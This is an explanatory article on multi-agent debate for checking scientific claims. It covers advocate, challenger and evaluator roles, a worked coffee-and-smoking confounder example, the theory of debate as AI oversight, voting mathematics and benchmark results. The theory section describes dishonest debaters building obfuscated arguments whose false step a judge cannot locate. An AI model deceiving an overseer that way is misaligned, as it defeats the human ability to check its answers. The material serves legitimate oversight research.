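# Multi-agent debate for checking scientific claims: the advocate, challenger and evaluator roles, and whether debate improves factuality

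## The three roles and how a claim passes through them

Multi-agent debate is a family of methods in which several language models, or several copies of one model, exchange arguments before the system settles on an answer. One use is claim verification, which means deciding whether a body of evidence supports a claim, refutes it, is mixed, or is too thin to decide. Designers often assign three roles for this task. An advocate argues for the claim, a challenger looks for errors, missing support and rival explanations, and an evaluator weighs the arguments and gives a verdict.

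Researchers give these roles to separate agents because they distrust a single model's reading of the evidence. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), which describes an automated research system, attributes the problem to incentives, since a model that has just proposed a hypothesis has no structural reason to disconfirm it. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from fact-checking, in which a system had to judge the claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas. Its search had found a recent source with exactly that figure, but the model relied on an older passage, which gave 36% for 2008, and rejected the claim. Human fact-checkers at PolitiFact guard against such errors by arguing over one another's draft assessments, and He and colleagues modelled their approach on those meetings.

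An agent is a language model with instructions and any memory, tools or documents the designer connects to it. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) include planning and tool use in their definition in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, a survey of 141 studies. In claim verification, though, an agent is often just one call to a model with a role written into the prompt, so two opposed agents may well be the same model called twice. An agent "reads" a passage when software puts the passage into its input, and it "argues" when its output follows an instruction to make a case.

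In these systems, a claim is a single statement that evidence can support or undermine. *ScienceMeter* (2025) defines a scientific claim as an atomic, verifiable statement of a finding about one aspect of a scientific entity or process. "Coffee drinking raises the risk of a certain lung disease" would qualify. In a made-up example, a study follows 1,000 coffee drinkers and 1,000 non-drinkers, and 64 of the drinkers and 28 of the non-drinkers develop the disease. The risk is 6.4% among drinkers and 2.8% among non-drinkers, or about 2.3 times as high for drinkers. The advocate can easily use these figures to support the claim.

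### The four verdicts

The usual labels come from *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a dataset of 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Annotators gave each claim one of four verdicts. A claim is "supported" when the arguments and evidence bear it out, and "refuted" when they contradict it. "Not enough evidence" applies when they leave some part of the claim neither supported nor refuted. "Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are true but misleading, such as "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only ever run unopposed.

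It is hard to draw the line between "refuted" and "not enough evidence". The annotators' guidelines give the example of a claim that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence. Nobody could find an earlier one, but records of one might not be online, so the label is "not enough evidence". No document denies the claim "Shakira is Canadian" either, but so much is known about the singer that a hidden Canadian citizenship is very unlikely, and annotators may choose "refuted". When a second set of annotators relabelled 100 claims, agreement was 0.619 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so any system tested on this data is scored against somewhat noisy labels.

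Two of the guidelines apply to the coffee claim. When a claim has the form "X leads to Y", the verdict is about whether X causes Y, so showing that coffee drinkers fall ill more often is not enough. Missing support also does not count as refutation, so annotators had to choose "not enough evidence" even when the original fact-checking site had called a claim false for lack of proof.

### Two procedures under one name

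In one kind of debate, opposed sides argue before a separate evaluator. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems, with a human as judge. In the other kind, which has no sides, several agents answer a question independently, then revise their answers after receiving each other's, and repeat this until they agree or reach the round limit. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) established this version in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*.

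Three peers debating the coffee claim might start with "supported", "supported" and "not enough evidence". If the third has mentioned smoking, the other two may take the point up in the next round, or the third may drop it and join the majority. None of the peers is assigned to find objections, whereas a challenger is, even when there is no valid objection to find. The evaluator therefore has to recognise when an objection is empty.

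Motger and colleagues sorted 151 debate designs from 141 studies and found that the agents decide collectively in 52.3% of the designs and a designated judge decides in 39.1%. Papers call both kinds "debate", but results from one kind do not apply to the other without further argument.

### What each role reads, produces and aims at

In DebateCV, a system by He and colleagues, the advocate receives the claim and a set of evidence passages. It must break the claim into its components and cite the passages that support them, aiming to make the best case for the claim rather than a balanced one. The advocate's instructions are stricter in *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026), where the task is scoring essays, and forbid any mention of weaknesses.

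The challenger in DebateCV receives the same passages plus the advocate's argument. It offers counter-evidence and alternative explanations, and questions whether the advocate's evidence is sufficient. In *AutoResearchClaw*, a "skeptic" plays this role by questioning statistical significance and flagging possible confounders in the system's own experimental results, while an "optimist" highlights the strong findings. *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate* (Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues, 2026) has a plaintiff argue for the claim and a defence counsel argue against it, so the defence, despite its name, is the challenger.

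The evaluator reads the exchange, and usually the evidence, then gives a verdict with reasons. It should have no stake in the outcome. The adjudicator in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) makes no arguments, holds no belief and has no access to the debaters' personas, so that its verdict depends on their arguments. In DebateCV, the evaluator is called the moderator and also runs the debate. After each round it summarises the new points and notes evidence missing on either side, and it ends the debate once the debaters repeat themselves.

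The "Tribunal" that Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues built in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) has a quite different evaluator. The advocate and challenger receive the same passages, and neither sees the other's reply. Each returns findings labeled as supporting or refuting the claim, with word-for-word quotations attached. A program discards any quotation that does not occur in the passage it cites. An auditing model then receives the remaining quotations, without the labels or the proposer's name, and reports whether they show the claim to be true, false or neither. The program admits a finding only if the auditor's result matches the proposer's label and the quotations cover the whole claim, including details such as the population and period. The verdict is "refuted" if only refuting findings are admitted, "supported" if only supporting ones are, and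 "conflicting" if both are and nothing resolves the conflict. If no findings are admitted, the Tribunal abstains.

### The coffee claim with and without the smoking table

The challenger answers the advocate's 64 against 28 by raising smoking as another possible explanation. Smokers may drink more coffee, and smoking may cause the disease. Smoking would then be a confounder, a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the effect and so can create a misleading association between them. Suppose the evidence includes the study's breakdown by smoking.

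| | Smokers who fell ill | Non-smokers who fell ill | All who fell ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee drinkers | 60 of 600 (10%) | 4 of 400 (1%) | 64 of 1,000 (6.4%) |
| Non-drinkers | 20 of 200 (10%) | 8 of 800 (1%) | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) |

The risk is 10% for smokers and 1% for non-smokers, whether or not they drink coffee. The whole gap between coffee drinkers and non-drinkers arises because 600 of the drinkers smoke, compared with only 200 of the non-drinkers. If both groups had the same share of smokers, say the 40% found in all 2,000 people, each would have a risk of 4.6%.

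From this table, the evaluator can conclude that the causal claim is refuted, provided that the percentages are the true risks (in a real study of this size, chance could hide a small effect of coffee) and that coffee does not lead people to smoke. If it did, coffee would raise the risk through smoking, and the same table would be compatible with the claim. A weaker claim, that coffee drinkers get the disease more than twice as often as non-drinkers, is still true on these numbers, though an annotator could fairly call it cherry-picking because it leaves out smoking.

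Without the table, the challenger can still raise the same objection about smoking, and it is just as reasonable, but the evaluator cannot tell whether it is right. If 400 people in each group had smoked, smoking would have added about as many cases to one group as to the other, and the gap of 36 cases would need some other explanation. The counts alone don't show whether the study was like that or like the one in the table. The evaluator can conclude that the counts do not establish a causal link, so the verdict is "not enough evidence". Choosing "refuted" would mean treating a possible explanation as a demonstrated one. Irving and colleagues made the general point with the example of a coin, where two debaters cannot usefully argue over heads or tails if nobody ever reveals it.

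A challenger can raise an objection that only further evidence can settle, and systems handle such objections very differently. DebateCV's moderator reads the full objection and is instructed to note gaps in the evidence. In the Tribunal, the objection never reaches the auditor because the challenger has no passage about smoking to quote. The auditor may still notice on its own that the counts show only an association, in which case the Tribunal abstains. If it misses this, the advocate's quotation passes the audit and the verdict is "supported".

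Chowdhury and colleagues let the debaters search for more evidence in response to an objection. In every round, each side names a gap in the evidence and proposes a query to a collection of medical abstracts, which might retrieve the smoking table. If it doesn't, and the judges find the case inconclusive, the claim counts as supported, by analogy with the presumption of innocence in court. With only the coffee counts as evidence, that rule would accept a causal claim that nobody has shown to be true.

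### Design choices

The systems met so far differ in several respects at once.

| | He and colleagues | Pavlíček and colleagues | Chowdhury and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | Assigned | Free, with a different focus for each proposer | Assigned, then swapped for a second debate | None |
| Rounds | Until the arguments repeat; closing verdict after three | One pass, no rebuttal | Up to ten, with early stopping | Mostly two |
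| What the debaters see | Same evidence and each other's arguments | Same evidence, not each other's findings | A shared pool that grows by search, and each other's arguments | Each other's earlier answers |
| Models | Same, or small debaters with a larger moderator | Same or different, depending on the condition | A mix of models across counsel and judges | Mostly copies of one |
| Verdict | Moderator | Fixed rule applied to audited findings | Majority of three judges | The answer on which the agents converge |

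Assigning stances guarantees that one agent attacks the claim, but it also produces attacks that go too far. DebateCV's challenger must argue that the claim is false, even when the only evidence is the coffee counts, which justify only the objection that it is unproven. Motger and colleagues note that fixed stances may impose conflict on tasks that do not call for it. In the Tribunal, either proposer may return supporting or refuting findings, and both are instructed never to manufacture an opposing position. Their instructions differ in one line, which directs the advocate to look for the strongest complete case and the challenger to look for counter-evidence, missing qualifiers and errors of context. DebateCV also loosens the stance a little after the first round by having the advocate say whether it agrees with the opposing argument.

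What each agent sees matters at least as much. A challenger who reads the advocate's case first, as in DebateCV and the essay-scoring system, can target its weak points but may also adopt its framing. The Tribunal's challenger doesn't see the case first, so it avoids that risk but can't offer a rebuttal. Motger and colleagues require an actual discussion with opposing arguments over multiple rounds, so the Tribunal probably wouldn't count as a debate by their criteria. Agents may also differ in access to the evidence. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), an "evidence reader" can use the supporting text, while agents without access have to rely on their role and the debate so far. A skeptic without access could name smoking from general knowledge but couldn't check whether the study had recorded it.

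In the survey, 81.5% of the designs use copies of a single model in a debate and 27.8% mix different models, with some studies trying both. Copies are cheaper to run and make it easier to attribute a result to the debate procedure, but they are also more likely to miss the same errors.

### Majority vote

A simpler alternative to debate is to ask one model the same question several times, with no discussion, and take the most common answer. The answers vary because models usually generate text with some randomness, or because the experimenter changes a detail that should not affect the answer. Pavlíček and colleagues, for example, call their model five times with the passages in a different order each time, and count a tie as not enough information. If five readings of the coffee counts give "not enough evidence" three times, "supported" once and "refuted" once, the result is "not enough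 evidence". Many debates also end with a vote, but by then the agents have read one another's arguments.

Voting is the right comparison because any debate makes several model calls. If a debate beats a single call, the gain may come from the arguments or merely from the extra attempts, and comparing the two can't show which. A vote that uses about the same amount of compute as the debate includes the extra attempts without the arguments. In a debate among peers, a vote can be taken from the agents' first answers, which they give before reading one another's. Counting those answers gives the result without discussion, and any later change comes from the discussion.

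Voting corrects a mistake only if most of the calls avoid it. If the model tends to overlook smoking, it will probably do so in most of the five calls. The vote will then return "supported", and the agreement between calls will make that verdict look more reliable than it is. A challenger told to look for other explanations might catch the mistake, even when it is the same model.

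## Theory: when argument should lead a judge or a group to the truth

Whether an objection leads to a better verdict depends on who weighs it, and theorists have studied two settings. In the first, two debaters argue before a judge who knows less than they do, as Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. The results are mostly hopeful but depend on strong assumptions. In the second, a group of equals vote or revise their answers, and the best-known result is that discussion adds nothing on average.

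### Attacking one step at a time

In the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge then picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. Each reply attacks the statement before it, so beaches and the weather never come up, and an agent who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses. The complete case for Bali is a huge tree of arguments and counterarguments. The judge follows only one branch, but if both agents choose the best replies available, the outcome of that branch is good evidence about the whole tree.

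Counting primes shows how much work this can save the judge. In a small version of an example from the same paper, Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her total, so she says there are four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The four is correct, so Bob disputes the three. Alice splits that into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the two. She then claims one in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob disputes the second, and Alice has to name either 14 or 15 as a prime. If she picks 15, the judge divides it by 3 and Bob wins. The judge only has to add a few small numbers and test one number for primality. Each round halves the range, so a false count over a billion numbers would take about 30 rounds to expose.

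Irving and colleagues turned this into a theorem about judges with limited computing time. Their judge can do only a polynomial amount of work, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Without help, the judge can solve the problems in the class P. With one adviser who proposes a solution, the judge can check answers to problems in NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are easy to verify. With two opposed debaters and a polynomial number of turns, the judge can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in board games of limited length.

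The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, and a judge who is always right about the last step. In the small example, Bob had to know that the range from 8 to 15 contains two primes, not three. No real machine could count the primes in a large enough range. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results only as analogies. They rest the practical case on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they consider an empirical matter. A liar has to support each false statement with another one, while the opponent only has to point to one that fails.

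They tested the game on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier, which recognised the digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels picked at random. Two debaters could see the whole image. One named the correct digit and the other a false one, and they then took turns revealing pixels. With six pixels revealed, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could use whichever of the nine false digits worked best. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest debater won on 74.4%. The debaters had full access to the judge when searching for moves, and they could not fake a pixel.

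Unlike a count of primes, a scientific argument often still holds when one step is wrong. A causal claim may rest on several weak pieces of evidence, and refuting one of them does not show that the claim is false. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

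*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people played the debate game over physics questions. Stricter rules dealt with evasive and ambiguous answers, but a dishonest debater could still often build an argument so long that neither side could find the error in it, although both knew there was one. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a huge product of two secret primes. Mathematical tests show that it has factors without revealing what they are. In a slightly tightened version of their example, the dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none between X and its square root. One of these statements must be false, but an honest debater who could say which one for any X could also factor the number. The honest debater can therefore reply only that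 there is an error somewhere. The dishonest debater can give the same reply to the long proof that the tests are reliable.

Spot checks don't reliably distinguish an honest argument from a long argument with one false step. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, checking 50 steps at random finds the false one 5% of the time. Otherwise, the judge sees 50 sound steps, as with an honest argument.

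Such arguments do not require cryptography. In Barnes and Christiano's method, the debater picks a supporting statement that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. After ten such statements, a debater defending a wrong answer has almost certainly relied on a false one, without knowing which. If the chances are independent, all ten are true only about once in 1,000 times. A judge cannot identify these arguments by their length, because the honest arguments about physics were also long. Two of them already had around 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out.

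A scientific version might be a statistical analysis that makes forty adjustments and reaches an implausible result. The challenger may be right that something has gone wrong, but a challenger with no case would also say that one of the forty adjustments is probably a mistake.

The problem weakens the hope behind the PSPACE theorem. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with its own resources. They also distinguish knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning, which debate checks, from knowledge gained by seeing many examples. For example, an epidemiologist who has read thousands of studies may be right to distrust a result but unable to lay out the reasons as a chain of premises.

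### Two revised protocols

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the need for the honest debater to have unlimited computing power. In their protocols, an honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge answers a fixed number of questions however long the argument is. In the simplest case, one debater writes out every step of a calculation. The other repeats the calculation and points to a wrong step, and the judge examines only that step. The results also cover human judges whose answers vary at random.

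This approach requires somebody to write out the whole argument in steps that a careful person could check. For a legal contract, the judge might read only a few sentences, but the debater would need a full justification for all of them. Much expert knowledge does not come in this form. It is also unclear how often a second debater is necessary, since *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops doubly efficient protocols with a single prover for calculations that draw on outside judgements.

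*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the step-by-step attack but changes the roles. A prover breaks the claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then picks one probability and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If an argument contains an error that neither side can locate, the estimator can still assign low probabilities, and the prover will have no reliable way to show that any one of them is too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this with not much more computation than the prover uses, and that it wins on average against a dishonest prover.

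An honest prover also needs the argument to meet a condition called stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not have a large effect on the main claim. An argument with 100 independent steps, all of them necessary, is unstable. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, the conclusion has a 90% chance, but at 99% per step it has only a 37% chance. No judge of scientific evidence can reliably tell 99% from 99.9%, so an argument like this is of little use even when it is correct. By contrast, a claim that holds if at least three of five independent findings hold is stable. Lowering the probability of each finding from 90% to 85% only lowers the probability of the claim from 99% to 97%.

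The protocol rejects a true claim if the prover cannfind a stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safe way to err. In a July 2026 revision, they corrected an error in the main theorem caused by their original definition of stability.

### Claims that depend on missing data

All of these protocols need the argument to end at something the judge can check directly. In the prime example, this was the number 15. The 2023 protocols give the debaters and the judge an "oracle", a black box that answers queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let it represent human judgement, search results and sensor readings. In the coffee case, the disputed step is how many people in each group smoked. If nobody recorded this, no query can return the answer, and cleverer debaters would not help.

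The theorems also require an honest side that can win. If the advocate and the challenger have fixed stances, neither side can win honestly when the correct verdict is "not enough evidence", because both stances are wrong. The agents in the 2018 game can choose their own answers, and Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward an agent who admits ignorance and can justify it. Without the need for justification, an agent could plead ignorance on every question.

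Sometimes an agent can show, in a way that the judge can check, that the evidence doesn't settle the question. The totals in the coffee study fit the earlier table, in which smoking explains the whole gap, but they also fit this one, which has 400 smokers in each group.

| | Smokers who fell ill | Non-smokers who fell ill | All who fell ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee drinkers | 52 of 400 (13%) | 12 of 600 (2%) | 64 of 1,000 |
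| Non-drinkers | 22 of 400 (5.5%) | 6 of 600 (1%) | 28 of 1,000 |

Here coffee drinkers have at least twice the risk among both smokers and non-smokers, so smoking does not explain the gap. A challenger who presents both tables as possibilities shows that the totals can't settle whether smoking explains it, and the judge only has to add up the columns to check this. This works only if an agent can argue for "not enough evidence" and win.

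In prover-estimator debate, the estimator could give a middling probability to the statement that smoking was equally common in both groups, and the prover would have no data to challenge that probability. The argument for the causal claim would then probably fail. This is the right result as long as the evaluator does not record the claim as "refuted".

### Voting and shared errors

The mathematics of voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose each member of a group chooses between a right and a wrong answer, each has the same probability above one half of being right, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then more accurate than one member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. With three agents who are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two in 44.1%, so the majority is right in 78.4%.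 If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right in 35.2% of cases, which is worse than a single agent.

The majority's advantage over a single agent depends mostly on the agents being independent. Suppose that half the time the three agents share a single draw, so that they are all right or all wrong together. The majority is then right in 74.2% of cases, the average of 78.4% (when the agents are independent) and 70% (when they share a draw). Adding agents also improves accuracy less than it would if they were always independent.

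| Number of agents, each right 70% of the time | Independent errors | One shared draw half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 74.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 76.8% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 80.1% |
| Very many | close to 100% | close to 85% |

Repeated calls to one model also share errors, because some questions mislead it nearly every time. Suppose that each call is independently right 85% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 10% of the time on the remaining fifth. The average is still 70%. A majority vote of three is right 75.7% of the time, and adding more calls never raises this above 80%, because a larger group is even more likely to be wrong on the misleading questions. The experiments on diversity address how strongly the errors of real models coincide.

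*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that a large enough vote will find the right answer as long as each agent is more likely to choose it than any other single answer. When there are more than two possible answers, that probability can be below one half. However, the paper's bound is too loose to be very informative for groups of realistic size. For five agents who are each right 70% of the time, it gives a success rate of at least 33%, but the exact rate is 83.7%.

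### Why exchanging answers may change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues then asked what discussion adds to the vote. In their model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent, itself included, that gave that answer. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a coloured ball and returns it with another of the same colour.

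For example, three copies of an agent might each start with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on the wrong one, giving each a 70% chance of answering correctly. After they have all seen the three answers, each copy's total weight has risen from 10 to 13.

| Right answers in the round | How often this happens | New chance of answering correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.3% | 10/13, or 76.9% |
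| 2 | 44.1% | 9/13, or 69.2% |
| 1 | 18.9% | 8/13, or 61.5% |
| 0 | 2.7% | 7/13, or 53.8% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the middle column, is exactly 70%. In general, if the total weight is W, the chance of a right answer is p and n agents answer, then the weight on the right answer is pW and the expected addition to it is pn. The new expected share is (pW + pn)/(W + n), which equals p. The share is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value is always its present value. Some debates move towards the truth and others away from it, but on average the agents are no more likely to be right after the exchange than before.

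The exchange can even make the majority vote slightly less accurate. In the example, the vote is right 78.4% of the time before the exchange and 78.0% after it. If the agents start with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so that each new answer sways them more, the figure after the exchange drops to 74.5%. Each agent is as accurate as before, but they have all seen the same three answers, so they now tend to be right or wrong together.

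Choi and colleagues state one formal condition, that an agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it hears from, including itself. Identical agents who all hear one another meet this condition, but agents in a ring, who hear only their neighbours, may not. A more important assumption is that agents update by counting every answer equally, whatever reasons come with it. An agent that says "not enough evidence" and points to the missing smoking table adds one to the weight of its answer, and so does an agent that says "supported" and gives no reasons. The theorem therefore applies to real debates only to the extent that language models update by counting answers.

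### What the experiments found

To test this, Choi and colleagues ran five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense, sentence completion and human preferences. They compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after several rounds of debate. In the debates described below, every agent saw every other agent's answer.

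| Average accuracy over the seven sets | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The vote outscored debate with at most a third of the calls that two rounds of debate needed. Much of the gap for Qwen comes from 100 arithmetic problems, on which the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. Without these problems, Qwen averages 73.2% with the vote and 73.4% with debate, while Llama averages 69.7% with the vote and 67.2% with debate. On the medical questions, Qwen's debates beat the vote by up to 2.2 points, or six questions out of 272, but Llama's debates scored lower than the vote. Overall, voting was at least as good as debate, but the margin depended heavily on the task.

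On the school mathematics problems, whether debate beat the vote depended on how Choi and colleagues extracted the agents' final answers. When they used the method from the original peer-debate study by Du and colleagues, debate won by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told the agents to put their final answers in a fixed format, the vote won by 94.0% to 88.7%. Some of the early evidence for debate may therefore have come from software that failed to read correct answers.

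The evidence for the martingale is mixed. Choi and colleagues describe the agents' average accuracy as essentially flat across rounds. For Qwen on medicine, it was 80.2% in both the first and fifth rounds. On formal logic, however, it fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%, which looks more like harm than neutrality. They also tested the martingale more directly on formal logic by running the next round five times from the same starting point, with each agent receiving answers from only some of the others. The average stayed within about two points of its previous value.

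The results are about peers who revise their answers to questions. None of the seven sets includes a body of evidence to check a claim against, and no agent had the job of challenger.

### Similar models and the first majority

*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) explains why copies of a model may settle on one answer too quickly. It describes an agent as inferring an underlying idea, or latent concept, from the question and the other agents' replies, then answering in line with it. Each reply multiplies the odds in favour of the ideas that would make such a reply likely.

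Suppose an agent on its own considers smoking four times as likely as causation to explain the coffee figures, and a reply favouring causation is twice as likely if causation is the right explanation as it is if smoking is. Two such replies make the odds even, and five make causation eight times as likely as smoking. If the five replies come from copies of one model that overlooked smoking for the same reason, they provide little more evidence than one, but the formula treats them as five independent replies.

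Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar replies grows, a single idea comes to determine the next answer and outweighs both the dissenting replies and the question itself. They also prove that expected accuracy falls as more of the agents share a misconception. Adding more models may not help, since models trained on similar data are likely to make similar errors. The first result is about very large groups, while real debates often have between two and six agents. The analysis also assumes that a reply can affect an agent only through the idea the agent infers from it.

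An experiment supports the general tendency. Researchers planted a randomly chosen answer in some of 11 replies, and models were more likely to repeat it the more often it appeared. Because the answer was chosen at random, its frequency was not evidence that it was true.

Debate can look better than it is when agents adopt the majority's first answer. If three independent agents are each right 70% of the time and all adopt the majority's answer, each ends up right 78.4% of the time. Debate then beats a single agent by 8.4 percentage points, but a vote on the first answers would have given the same verdicts.

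Estornell and Liu tried to prevent convergence by removing near-duplicate replies, keeping the most relevant ones, and having a model list and correct the misconceptions in each reply, which is close to a challenger's job. On questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 scored 61% alone, 63% in an ordinary debate among six copies and 69% with all three changes. Estornell and Liu did not report a plain vote on the six first answers alongside these figures, so how much the discussion contributed is unknown.

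### What would make debate better than a vote

To beat a majority vote, a debate has to overturn some majorities. If three independent agents are each right 70% of the time, exactly one is right on 18.9% of questions, and discussion could correct the majority's error. On another 44.1%, exactly two are right, so the vote gives the correct verdict but discussion could change it to a wrong one. A lone wrong agent is therefore 2.3 times as common as a lone right one, and debate helps only if the lone right agent persuades the others at more than 2.3 times the rate of the lone wrong one. If the lone right agent succeeded 30% of the time and the lone wrong one 10%, debate would gain 5.7 percentage points by correcting errors and lose 4.4 by introducing them.

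Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, emphasise the errors that debate repairs, noting that a majority vote can fail even when individual agents have the right answer. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) treats their theory, that discussion can amplify a correct answer once it is present, as complementary to the neutral result of Choi and colleagues. The two are compatible if agents are sometimes, but not always, swayed more by right answers than by wrong ones.

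Choi and colleagues measured how much such an advantage could help. When they stopped agents from changing a right answer, Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, but this method requires knowing the answers in advance. A practical substitute, in which agents kept any answer that matched the previous majority, reached 75.2%, still below the plain vote's 76.9%.

Several extensions from 2026 look for an advantage that does not need an answer key. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), each agent also privately critiques what it has read, and its accuracy rises on average if the critique favours the right answer more than the agent's current belief does. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) treats the other agents' replies as noisy evidence, which can move an agent towards the truth if the replies are informative enough. A challenger could supply the same kind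 of advantage if an objection backed by the smoking table moves the evaluator more than an unsupported one. This assumption is close to the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and it needs testing in the same way.

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), agents state their confidence and give more weight to confident answers. Zhu and colleagues prove that this raises expected accuracy from round to round if confident answers are more often right. In the earlier example with weights of 7 and 3, the agents' chance of being right rises from 70% to 73.8% in one round if right answers count double, but falls to 66.0% if the agents are more confident when wrong and wrong answers count double. Language models often express high confidence in wrong answers, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to report confidence more accurately and to use other agents'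 confidence.

Zhu and colleagues tested the trained agents on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that the training had not included. Qwen scored 35.0%, compared with 33.5% for a vote among five agents, and Llama scored 35.2%, compared with 29.0%. The debates took five rounds, so they used about five times as many calls as the vote. They also trained agents to pick the best answer without rewarding accurate confidence, and started them from a more varied set of answers. Those agents scored 35.3% and 35.0%, so stated confidence may not have produced the gain on this test.

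## Benchmark tests: debate against a single model on science and health claims

Researchers most often test debate by giving the same questions to a debate system and a single model and comparing their scores. The debate system often scores higher, sometimes by ten percentage points or more. But debate systems usually have other advantages too, such as extra searches or a specially trained judge, and only the gain that remains after accounting for these is evidence that debate itself helps.

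### The founding result

Du and colleagues ran a test in 2023 that set the design for later ones. Three copies of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, answered each question and revised their answers over two rounds. Three of the six tasks tested facts: writing short biographies of 524 computer scientists, answering 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU (a large collection of exam questions), and naming valid moves in chess games.

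| | Biographies | Exam questions | Chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.0% | 63.9% | 29.3% |
| One agent reviewing its own answer | 68.3% | 57.7% | 38.8% |
| Debate among three agents | 73.8% | 71.1% | 45.2% |

Debate had the best score on every task. On the exam questions, though, its lead over one agent was only about seven questions, and each score has a margin of error of nearly five points. Du and colleagues left majority voting out of this comparison because free-text answers, such as biographies, are hard to count. But each exam answer is a single letter, so they could have taken a vote on the three agents' first answers, which would have shown what the discussion added.

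A biography can score higher by leaving out doubtful facts as well as by getting more facts right. ChatGPT compared each biography with a list of facts from Wikipedia and answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" for each fact, and the uncertain ones did not count. For example, a biography with six facts right and four wrong scores 60%. If the agents disagree about two of the wrong facts and drop them, the score rises to six out of eight, or 75%, without any new correct facts. Du and colleagues saw agents leave out facts they disagreed on. This is useful in a fact-checker because a missing date does less harm than a false one, but agents can do it without finding the right date.

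In some debates, all the agents started with wrong answers but reached the right one, which a vote on their first answers could not have produced. In others, they agreed on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed that it was correct.

### Why a model that reviews itself gets stuck

On the exam questions, an agent that reviewed its own answer did worse than one that simply answered. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) calls the underlying problem "degeneration of thought". Once a model is confident of an answer, it produces no new ideas when it reflects further, even if the answer is wrong.

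In one of their puzzles, a circle rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius, and the task is to find how many times the small circle turns. The model divided one circumference by the other and got 3. When told to reflect, it said it had used the correct formula and kept its answer. In a debate, the challenger pointed out that the trip around the large circle adds one more turn, which makes 4. Liang and colleagues suggest that self-review fails because of biases learned in training, resistance to change and the lack of outside feedback. Debate addresses at least the last of these, since the opponent provides feedback.

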